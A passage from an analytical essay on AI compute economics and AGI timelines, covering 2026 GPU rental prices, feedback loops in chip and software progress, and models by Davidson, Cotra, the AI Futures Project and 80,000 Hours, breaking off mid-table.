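In the same week, SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX, which merged with xAI and rents out part of its data centres, had cut its rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) summarises press reports of the note. The new price is reportedly about what SpaceX's largest customers pay, and one of its contracts supports this. Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs and related equipment, according to Wccftech, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. So SpaceX had stopped charging small customers extra for scarcity.

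Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX now offers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips equal about 50,000 H100s, or only about 4% of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

New supply explains at least part of the fall. For most of 2026, large developers and cloud companies took nearly all new chips on contracts of up to five years, leaving few for short-term renters. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), reports that an Nvidia programme is now adding more than 600 megawatts of computing capacity to the market, mostly on contracts of one to three years. New US export rules have freed about 300 megawatts that customers abroad used to rent. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, and attributes this to new supply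 rather than weaker demand.

There are also some signs of weaker demand. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who think some startups rented more servers than they could use. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Elon Musk says that rents are falling only for groups of up to about 5,000 GPUs, while large, tightly connected clusters are getting more expensive. Musk has an interest in saying this because SpaceX rents out GPUs, but training a large model does require that kind of cluster.

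In early December, a B200 still cost $8.92 an hour to rent on Ornn's index, 40% more than three months earlier, while SemiAnalysis' index rose 20% over the same period. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports both figures, along with an Ornn manager's view that the November fall was a one-off. So a given chip cost much more to rent at the end of 2026 than at the start, although chips were getting better.

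### The argument for much dearer compute

In summer 2026 Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that compute prices would keep rising. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and its compute only threefold, so each unit of compute had to earn 3.3 times as much as the year before. A developer can earn more per unit by widening its profit margin, using more of its compute to serve customers, or passing on a higher price for compute.

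All of these were happening, but he thinks the first two will soon run out. Anthropic's margin on serving its best model had probably passed 80%, and it would have to reach the mid-90s to absorb another year of such growth. Developers also don't want to take more compute away from research. That leaves the price of compute, which would rise tenfold in about two years if it grew 3.3-fold a year.

He also estimates that if an AI as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100, the chip could earn over $250,000 a year at current wages. That is about $28.50 an hour, or 11 to 14 times April's contract prices.

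On the supply side, he divides the threefold yearly growth in compute into better chips (1.4×), new factories (1.2×) and wafers diverted from phones and other devices (1.8×). The diversion can't continue, because AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre production is due to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027, leaving few wafers to divert after that. Without it, compute would grow only about 1.7-fold a year (1.4 × 1.2), however much developers spent.

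Part of the argument has already weakened. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, equivalent to 4.6-fold growth a year. If revenue grows at that rate and compute triples each year, revenue per unit of compute rises only about 1.5-fold a year.

Developers' revenue also limits rents. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn over $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of GB300 chips, which costs about $12 billion a year to rent at $3 per GPU-hour. Ten times that rent would exceed what the chips earn, so developers could pay it only if their models earned more than today's. Dylan Patel expects a smaller increase. He thinks the two companies would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt a year to control 70% of the world's compute in 2028, compared with $10–15 million today. If safety rules kept them from releasing their best models, they would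 earn less per megawatt and couldn't bid as much.

The estimate based on engineers' wages is the weakest part, because wages would probably fall if millions of AI engineers appeared at once. Dwarkesh Patel replies that economists generally find skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, but he concedes that this influx might be too large and fast for that to hold. One of his readers suggests the $250,000 could drop to $50,000, which would be only two to three times the April contract prices. Another points out that Chinese open-weight models offer increasingly similar services at much lower prices.

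Dwarkesh Patel himself raises another objection, that high prices could bring new supply. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would get more expensive over the next decade. Ehrlich lost because high prices led people to find new supplies and substitutes. Patel thinks chips are different because chip supply responds more slowly than metal supply. This is plausible up to about 2028, but new factories ordered in response to today's prices could be open by the 2030s.

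It therefore seems quite possible that compute rents will double or triple by 2028, but a tenfold rise seems unlikely without AI that is close to AGI. If rents rise because AI has become much more valuable, the leading developers can pay them out of higher revenue. Universities and small companies can't, so they would run fewer experiments, and the field would lose some of the algorithmic ideas that come from outside the largest companies.

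### How budgets pay for better chips

Chip companies fund their research from sales, so growth in AI spending today also speeds up the hardware of a few years from now. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that each doubling of research inputs for computing hardware has historically produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. In the same form as the formula for software,

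FLOP per dollar = constant × (cumulative research)^5

At this rate, a 1.5-fold yearly gain in price-performance requires cumulative research to grow by only about 8% a year. If AI budgets then stop growing and chip companies hold their research spending constant, cumulative research grows by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. The yearly gain falls from 1.5-fold to about 1.35-fold in the fifth year and 1.26-fold in the tenth.

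The slowdown in hardware progress is faster if hardware research yields less than it used to, which is likely now that smaller transistors bring fewer benefits. If each doubling of research doubled price-performance twice, the yearly gain would fall to about 1.24-fold in the fifth year. A plateau in budgets would then slow AI progress first because developers would stop buying more chips each year, and later because the chips would improve more slowly.

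### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a task could still increase the total demand for chips. The economist William Stanley Jevons saw this happen with coal in the 19th century. More efficient steam engines made steam power cheaper, and people found so many new uses for it that coal consumption rose. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect, and they call it the Jevons paradox when the extra use is larger than the original saving.

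Which of these happens depends on how strongly demand reacts to price. Suppose that a 1% fall in price leads customers to buy about e% more AI work. If an algorithm halves the compute per task and the price halves too, customers buy 2^e times as many tasks, and

total compute needed = 2^e ÷ 2 = 2^(e − 1) times the old amount

At e = 1.5, demand for compute rises by 41%. At e = 1, it stays the same, and at e = 0.5, it falls by 29%. Customers' total spending changes by the same factor.

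Usage has grown as prices have fallen. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, handled 125 times as many tokens in a recent week as in January 2025. Galaxy attributes this to customers switching to cheap open models and spending the savings on more tokens, so usage grows even if budgets stay flat. But flat budgets correspond to e = 1, where the rebound cancels the saving and demand for compute doesn't grow. If customers behave this way, falling prices alone can't explain why compute is scarce.

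Evidence on spending supports the same conclusion. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that businesses' spending on AI has slowed sharply while their usage has surged. The lead economist at Ramp, a business expense company, says spending is slowing fastest among the heaviest users.

According to Parekh, rents for B200 chips increased 48% between late August and late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. If Anthropic had rented all its chips at those prices, the product of its markup and the chip time used per token would have had to fall by about two thirds in three months. Anthropic mostly pays long-term contract prices, so the real fall was probably smaller. Tunguz, in *How GPU Prices Can Double While AI Gets Cheaper*, attributes the cheaper tokens to efficiency, while Phillips stresses a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic and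 competition from open models. Both efficiency and competition probably contributed, but it isn't possible to tell from the public figures how much each did.

Chip rents can rise while customers' spending slows because developers also bid for chips to train models and run experiments, which Ramp's figures don't include. Better algorithms also increase demand by giving models new abilities. A coding agent that can finish a day's work creates demand that no price cut on an older model would have created. This effect is probably more important for forecasts than the rebound from cheaper tokens, because it brings in revenue that can pay for more compute.

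Algorithmic progress can also make hardware cheaper to own by keeping old chips useful. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Ornn argues that demand for such models keeps older GPUs in use longer, which spreads their cost over more years.

### AI in chip design, materials and manufacturing

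AI has helped improve production chips, though the documented gains are small. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips. Engineers checked the change and accepted it for a future TPU.

A better-known system, AlphaChip, arranges the large blocks of a chip so that the wires between them are short. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and Google has used it for several generations of TPU. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tested the published version and found that older optimisation methods often did as well or better. Google's researchers objected that the test left out pre-training on earlier chip designs. But even a perfect arrangement would not change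 price-performance much, because arranging blocks is only one of many steps in designing a chip.

In manufacturing, the clearest case is computational lithography. Light blurs as it passes through a mask, so engineers calculate a distorted pattern that will print the right shape. Nvidia's cuLitho software moves this calculation to GPUs, and in 2024 Nvidia announced that TSMC was putting it into production. Most of the speed-up comes from the GPUs, but Nvidia said an added step based on generative AI doubled the speed. This shortens the time needed to prepare a new chip but doesn't make each wafer cheaper to process.

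Results on new materials come from simulations and laboratories. Google DeepMind's *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which about 380,000 should be stable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined some of the predicted structures in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

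The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making most of its roughly 60 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed its data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that it had discovered no new materials.

All these results predate the models of late 2026, which can probably do much more of a chip engineer's work. Forethought still expects AI to automate chip research later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to the next inside companies such as TSMC and ASML, so AI developers have little of it to train on. The tasks are also more varied, and researchers have to test their ideas on physical equipment, which is slower than running a program.

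### Forethought's three feedback loops

Better AI could improve the software it runs on, the design of its chips, or the number of chips that factories make. Forethought treats these as separate feedback loops, each with its own delay. It gives rough odds that each loop would by itself keep accelerating once AI did all of the work, and rough limits on how far each could raise effective compute:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Maximum gain |
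|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including physical work | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

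The loops with longer delays have better odds because their returns seem to diminish less. Historically, FLOP per dollar has doubled five times for each doubling of research, which is far above the threshold of one. Forethought expects the figure for AI labour to be lower, but probably still above one, because the historical figure also reflects spending on equipment and chips are now closer to physical limits. In the production loop, twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in the robots would lift the loop above the threshold.

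The software loop is likely to come first because it is entirely virtual and has the shortest delay. The other loops would then add to it, so Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the software loop. An "AI-technology" explosion combines software with chip technology, and Forethought puts the odds that it would accelerate at 75%. A "full-stack" explosion uses all three loops, which raises the odds to 90%. These odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

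Two feedback loops can together produce accelerating progress even if each is too weak to do so alone. If software efficiency grows as (cumulative research)^0.7 and chip performance as (cumulative research)^0.5, effective compute, which is their product, grows as (cumulative research)^1.2. Each doubling of cumulative research then more than doubles effective compute, and so the number of AI researchers, even though neither exponent reaches 1 on its own. This assumes that research on software and on chips grows equally fast and that better chips take effect immediately.

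The second assumption is less realistic. A developer can install better software on every chip it owns, but a better chip design only improves chips that have yet to be made. This limit matters less when the stock of chips is growing quickly. The world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, so more than 60% of it was less than a year old, and a better design would have spread quickly. If factory output were flat, the same design would take several years to reach most of the stock.

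So the evidence is better on how strong the chip loops are than on how soon they could start. The historical returns are based on decades of data, though shrinking transistors made gains easier for much of that period. But AI's documented contributions to chips are still minor, and the third loop needs robots that can build and run factories. Forethought's limits are much less certain. For example, the 10¹²-fold figure for software assumes that human-level AI first takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train, which is about 10⁵ times the 10²⁴ FLOP or so that a person uses to learn. This gap is then multiplied by 10⁷, a guess at how far software could surpass the brain.

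### Davidson's model of all three factors

Tom Davidson built the first detailed simulation of algorithms, hardware and spending together in 2023, in a report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra's biological anchors extended each trend separately. In Davidson's model, the trends respond to research spending and to AI's own work:

- Companies spend money on AI research, chip research and training runs, and they spend more as AI becomes more valuable.
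- Research improves algorithms and FLOP per dollar, with diminishing returns.
- Together with training budgets, these give the effective compute of the largest training run.
- Effective compute determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do.
- AI then does that share of the work in AI research, chip research and the wider economy, which speeds up the earlier steps.

The model's main output is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that training the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, but the evidence for this is weak. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times as large needs only about ten times the compute to train, which suggests a small gap. The gap could be large if some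 tasks are far harder for AI than others, as they might be. He considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times as much compute plausible.

His results separate the effect of AI's own work from that of human investment:

| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple extrapolation of human investment | 8 |
| Full model, without AI automation | About 12 |
| Full model, with AI automation | About 5 |
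| Median of many runs with varied assumptions | About 3 |

AI automation shortens the transition by a factor of about 2.4. Across runs with varied assumptions, the transition takes from 0.8 years at the 10th percentile to 12.5 years at the 90th. The median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's framework with the same compute requirements, partly because of AI automation and partly because Davidson allows for larger training budgets.

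Some of the inputs are now out of date. In the simple extrapolation, effective compute grew fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold a year later. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows 11.25-fold a year, and at that rate developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 3.8 years without any extra help from AI. Davidson also assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled about once a year, but a reasonable estimate now is that it triples each year.

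Davidson's estimate of how much AI would speed up research has held up better. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he guessed that AI research would go 1.3 times as fast once AI had automated 20% of its cognitive tasks, and 1.8 times as fast at 40%. In August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's model-development work, and by the autumn AI assistance was probably making progress there 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. The comparison is loose because people still had to approve what Claude did.

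Davidson's 2023 model left out the time it takes to train and deploy new models, and he made a rough adjustment for this. His later work also changes the structure. Forethought's account of the three loops gives each one an explicit delay, and his 2025 model with Houlden focuses on software.

The 2023 model also makes FLOP per dollar depend on chip research, so it can't easily represent a year like 2026, when compute rents rose because developers were bidding against each other. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a later model from Epoch AI, comes closer to representing this because its investors choose how much to spend, and building up compute quickly is more expensive.

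## How much each route shortens the time to AGI

Simulations like Davidson's and GATE let each factor respond to the others, which makes it hard to see how much any one of them changes the date. A cruder calculation with constant growth rates makes this easier to see. Suppose that each year price-performance improves 1.35-fold, spending triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, all close to recent rates for a leading developer. Suppose also that AGI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, a number chosen for illustration.

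### Years saved by each route

With all three rates held constant,

years to AGI = log(required gain) ÷ (log(hardware growth) + log(spending growth) + log(algorithmic growth))

Each year, better chips multiply effective compute by 1.35, larger budgets by 3, and better algorithms by 3. Together they multiply it by 12.15, so a 10,000-fold gain takes 3.7 years. It would take 4.2 years if chips stopped improving today, and 6.6 years if either budgets stopped growing or algorithms stopped improving.

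Stopping a route would delay AGI by more time than doubling its growth rate would save. Doubling the logarithmic growth rate of price-performance, to 1.82-fold a year, would bring AGI about 0.4 years sooner. Doubling the rate for either spending or algorithms, to ninefold a year, would save 1.1 years, while stopping either would delay AGI by 2.9 years.

A one-off tenfold increase in the compute budget, followed by growth at the usual rate, brings AGI 0.9 years closer, because effective compute normally takes that long to grow tenfold. This saving is the same however far away AGI is, whereas faster growth in effective compute saves more time the further away AGI is.

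Doubling the algorithmic rate would speed up overall progress 1.44-fold. This is within the range of 1.3 to 1.7 for the effect of AI assistance at Anthropic, which makes the doubling more plausible. If the whole field got that boost and kept it, AGI would arrive about a year sooner in this example.

In this calculation, spending and algorithmic progress shorten the time to AGI equally only because they are treated as independent. If freezing compute budgets also slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to twofold a year, AGI would take 9.3 years instead of 6.6.

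### When AGI is further away

Now suppose AGI needs 100 million (10⁸) times today's effective compute. The last column of the table also assumes that spending triples each year for only four more years, then stays at 81 times today's level. The leading developers could keep tripling their budgets for only about four years unless AI transformed the economy.

| Change | Years to 10,000× | Years to 10⁸× | Years to 10⁸× if spending levels off |
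|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| Chips stop improving | 4.2 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| Spending stops growing now | 6.6 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Algorithms stop improving | 6.6 | 13.2 | 46.7 |
| Hardware rate doubles | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Algorithmic rate doubles | 2.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Budget rises tenfold at once | 2.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

If AGI is close, a sudden tenfold increase in budget saves more than twice as much time as doubling the rate of hardware progress. At 10⁸, the two save almost the same amount of time. If spending has a ceiling, the tenfold increase saves no time, because the developer only reaches the same ceiling earlier. In that case, faster hardware progress saves 1.8 years and faster algorithmic progress saves 4.4 years.

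Spending therefore matters most when the distance to AGI is short, but the routes that can keep going matter more as that distance grows. The 46.7-year figure in the table is an extreme case, in which slowly improving chips supply all the growth after the fourth year. The 10.0-year estimate is probably too optimistic, since algorithmic research would have less compute for experiments once budgets levelled off. If algorithmic progress slowed to twofold a year at that point, the wait would be 12.5 years.

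### Cotra's forecast and its record

Cotra's 2020 report did this calculation with a compute requirement based on biology. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, her median estimate of that requirement was 10³⁵ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude more than was used to train GPT-3.

The forecast that hardware price-performance could improve about 144-fold in 20 years, or about 1.28-fold a year, has held up well. *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks this down into 3× from more efficient transistors, 6× from chips designed for deep learning, and 2× each from spreading research costs over more years, lower sale prices and economies of scale. The forecast was also right that chip design would contribute more than transistor efficiency.

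Her spending path reaches $2.8 billion for the largest run in 2028. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (last updated in October 2026), projects that a run in 2028 will cost about $6 billion if the trend continues.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.32× a year, levelling off after a millionfold gain | 1.3–1.5× a year |
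| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.41× a year | Roughly on her path, perhaps twice as high by 2028 |
| Length of training runs | No growth | Runs got longer |
| Algorithms | 1.26–1.41× a year, levelling off after a gain of 10 to 100,000 times | About 3× a year |

Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from Hernandez and Brown (2020), which measured progress in image recognition. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly towards a narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. But according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she should have shortened it instead, because later research found that efficiency improves more slowly on easy tasks,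 where there is little room left for improvement, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

According to the same essay, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. This looks like a mistake, because the essay gives the same figure for the actual growth in physical compute, and the long-run rates in the table multiply to only about 2.4. The lower rate also fits her date better, since growing by twelve orders of magnitude from 2020 would take until about 2051 at 2.4-fold a year, but only until about 2042 at 3.6-fold.

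This gives a rough way to see what each error cost:

| Corrected input | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| None | 2051 |
| Algorithms only (3× a year) | 2036 |
| Physical compute only (3.6× a year) | 2038 |
| Both | 2032 |

Physical compute matters almost as much here as algorithms, which people usually blame for the late date. That probably overstates her error so far, because she expected spending to rise steeply until 2025 and slow down only afterwards. Much of the error in physical compute is therefore in her forecast for years still to come.

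Davidson's 2023 model underestimated the growth of effective compute, and *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* raises the rate to about 12-fold a year. John Crox reran the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's data and got a date of 2030 for AGI.

Cotra had shortened her own median to 2040 by 2022. The narrow spread of her forecast was a more serious fault than its late median, since the model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in 2022 that the spread was too narrow because the model used single values for the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress, as if they were known, instead of ranges.

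### Can anyone know how much compute AGI needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, rejected Cotra's whole method. He didn't trust the biological anchors, and he expected a paradigm change that a smooth rate of algorithmic progress can't represent. Nobody could have built an airliner in 1900 by spending more on the materials of the day. Similarly, if the methods of 2020 could never produce AGI, no amount of compute would be enough with those methods, and Cotra's calculation would have no starting figure.

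One of the two replies that Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* is that no such change has happened. The scaling laws have mostly held, and better methods have continued to act like a multiplier on compute. The main exception is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which he considers too small a change to count as a new paradigm. This reply is fair but incomplete, because the rate of progress on Epoch AI's index almost doubled at that point, and reaching AGI may still require something that scaling doesn't supply.

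His other reply is that the choice of anchor hardly affects the answer. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the date. But all the brain-based anchors assume that a network of about the brain's size, trained with known methods, would be enough. Yudkowsky doubted that assumption, so the agreement among the anchors does little to answer his objection.

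While effective compute is growing quickly, errors in estimating how much of it AGI requires have less effect on the forecast date. If it grows 12-fold a year, being wrong about the requirement by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by less than three years. At Cotra's rate of 2.4-fold a year, the same error moves it by almost eight.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Yudkowsky's point about method still stands, because estimating how much compute AGI requires is the hard part of the problem and Cotra got it seriously wrong. It's too early to say that she did, since nobody can check the estimate until AGI exists. Her corrected model gives a date near 2030, but for the same reason, this shows only that it agrees with other current forecasts.

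Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. AGI should therefore come earlier than Cotra's median, whether deep learning succeeds quickly or something replaces it. This argument has held up well, and it suggests treating a compute-based date as closer to a late estimate than a central one, unless the estimated compute requirement is far too low.

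Forecasters were comparing computers with brains long before Cotra, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) finds their record surprisingly good. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the later DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg both gave dates in the late 2020s, which now look far better than most people would have guessed then. But the method leaves a lot to judgement. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

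### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI soon automates AI research. Its newer model keeps Cotra's idea of effective compute but uses a benchmark as its reference point instead of the brain.

The forecasters start with METR's time horizon and estimate how it grows with effective compute. They then guess what horizon an AI would need to be an "Automated Coder", able to replace a leading developer's entire coding staff, and work out the effective compute required. To find the date, they project growth in chips, staff and experiments, and add AI's contribution to research along the way. For the period after the Automated Coder, they estimate how quickly AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments.

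The December 2025 version put a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone, in December 2031. The group's earlier model had put it in January 2027, using the median value for every input in both cases. The forecasters trace the five-year delay to four changes:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI assistance speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
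| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research also needs compute for experiments | 1 year |

The largest change partly corrected errors in the old model, which assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. This ignored that ideas get harder to find. A bug also exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. Changed assumptions about algorithmic research, including the compute for experiments, moved the date of AGI about three years later, and slower growth in compute and staff moved it one year later. In most of the model's runs, most of the progress towards AGI comes from software.

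The shape of the time-horizon trend matters as much as all of this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, assumed that each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last. With a plain exponential instead, his forecast for the Automated Coder was five years later, in 2034. Adding the recent, faster doubling time of about four months brought that forecast forward to 2030.

The dates have since moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported only slightly shorter timelines, but it had added two other ways to estimate what an Automated Coder would require, because nobody knows what time horizon it would need.

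One of these extrapolates revenue, and the other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI makes coders at leading companies twice as productive, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If the gain doubled only every ten months, the date would be early 2030. If today's speed-up were 1.5 instead of 2, the spring 2028 date would be only five months later. The result therefore depends far more on the doubling time, which comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys, than on how much AI helps today.

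All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo takes this as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same people guessed the inputs for all three and ran them through the same model. Readers of the AI Futures Project also objected that a company can sell much more AI while getting no closer to AI that works without human coders.

These forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments or companies to deliberately slow AI down should expect later dates. The model leaves out AI's contribution to chip research and manufacturing, though some of the forecasters shorten the later stages by hand to allow for it.

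### Extrapolating until the trends run out

80,000 Hours extrapolates trends instead of running a simulation. It multiplies fourfold yearly growth in training compute by threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency to get 12-fold growth in effective compute, and expects the main drivers of progress to continue until at least 2028. It also extrapolates revenue from frontier AI, which is about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $10 trillion around 2030. 80,000 Hours guesses that AI earning that much would be close to AGI, meaning it could do most remote work.

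By about 2029, AI may already use most of the world's advanced chip production, and further growth in compute would depend on new factories. If ASML's machines allow only 20% more chips a year and each chip improves by 30% a year, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year. The article estimates that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if growth in the number of researchers also slowed dramatically.

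The formula above gives about the same answer. Two years of 12-fold annual growth gives a 144-fold gain. With compute growing 1.5-fold a year, the same gain takes 3.3 years if algorithms still improve threefold a year, 4.5 years if they improve twofold, and 6.1 years if they improve 1.5-fold.

Suppose this slowdown starts two years from now, with algorithms then improving twofold a year. The 10,000-fold gain would take 5.8 years instead of 3.7, and the 10⁸-fold gain would take 14 years instead of 7.4. These delays explain why 80,000 Hours thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in the next few years than in any later period of the same length.

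The article gives about a 40% chance that AI has transformative effects within the next few years, a 30% chance that this takes longer but happens before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else, including decades of fairly normal progress. It acknowledges that these estimates can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so the best reading is that none of the three outcomes would be surprising.

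### Why a panel of experts expects AGI much later

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The panel included AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

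These dates leave out the 20% chance of no AGI this century. When we include it and interpolate between the experts' answers, their overall probability of AGI doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s, almost 30 years after Kokotajlo's median of November 2028 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The survey's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that a system has done this. A model that had automated AI research but was poor at managing a hospital would not count.

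Survey forecasts of AGI can depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The answers also changed a great deal depending on whether respondents gave the chance of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would have a given chance. The AI Futures Project takes this second effect as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI.

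Still, the definition can't explain most of the gap with Kokotajlo. His milestone is about as demanding in ability, since it requires AI to match the top experts, not just the 90th percentile. The requirements for cost, commercial release and agreement among the panel might add a few years, but hardly twenty. His assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down could account for more, depending on how likely the panel thought a slowdown was.

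Most of the remaining disagreement must be about bottlenecks and how far away AGI is. If effective compute kept growing 12-fold a year, AGI in 2050 would imply a requirement of about 10²⁵ times today's level, which hardly anyone would defend. With the slowdown described above, 2050 still implies a large requirement, around 10¹² times today's level. Kokotajlo's date implies only about 100 to 1,000 times today's level, depending on how much AI speeds up algorithmic research. People who expect AGI around 2050 therefore probably expect growth to slow even more, or doubt that effective compute is what AI lacks.

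80,000 Hours describes the case for that doubt as the strongest argument against its own view. Developers train AI most effectively on tasks whose answers are quick to check, such as maths and coding. But much professional work is ill-defined, takes months and depends on knowing the people involved. If AI stays poor at such work, it will be an excellent tool, but people will remain the bottleneck however much effective compute developers have. The usual reply is that AI has also been improving on messier tasks, from a lower starting point.

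Comparing forecasts for the next few years with actual progress should show which side is closer to the truth. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. In May 2026, while the survey was still open, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of just over three hours at that reliability, close to what both groups had predicted for the end of the year. If this task length doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours about half a year later. 80,000 Hours still put it at three hours in September, so it apparently hadn't grown much, but METR was also running out of tasks long enough to measure it.

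Short-range forecasts were good in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median prediction was about right on most benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. In 2026, more forecasts have been too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra writes that her January forecast for time horizons already looked clearly too conservative by early March. But these misses were mostly in software, maths and security, where people who expect AGI late also expect fast progress. The misses are therefore much weaker evidence about progress on the jobs that the panel's definition requires AI to master.

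## How each route changes the shape of progress

Forecasters who agree on the date of AGI can still disagree about the years before it, because the three routes spread their gains differently over time. Suppose each route acts alone for ten years. Price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year throughout. Spending triples for five years, reaches the limits on budgets and then grows 5% a year with the economy. Algorithms start out improving threefold a year, with AI systems doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and their later path depends on r, the returns to software research. Effective compute then grows by these factors:

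| Route acting alone | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.35× | 2.5× | 4.5× | 20× |
| Larger budgets | 3× | 27× | 243× | 310× |
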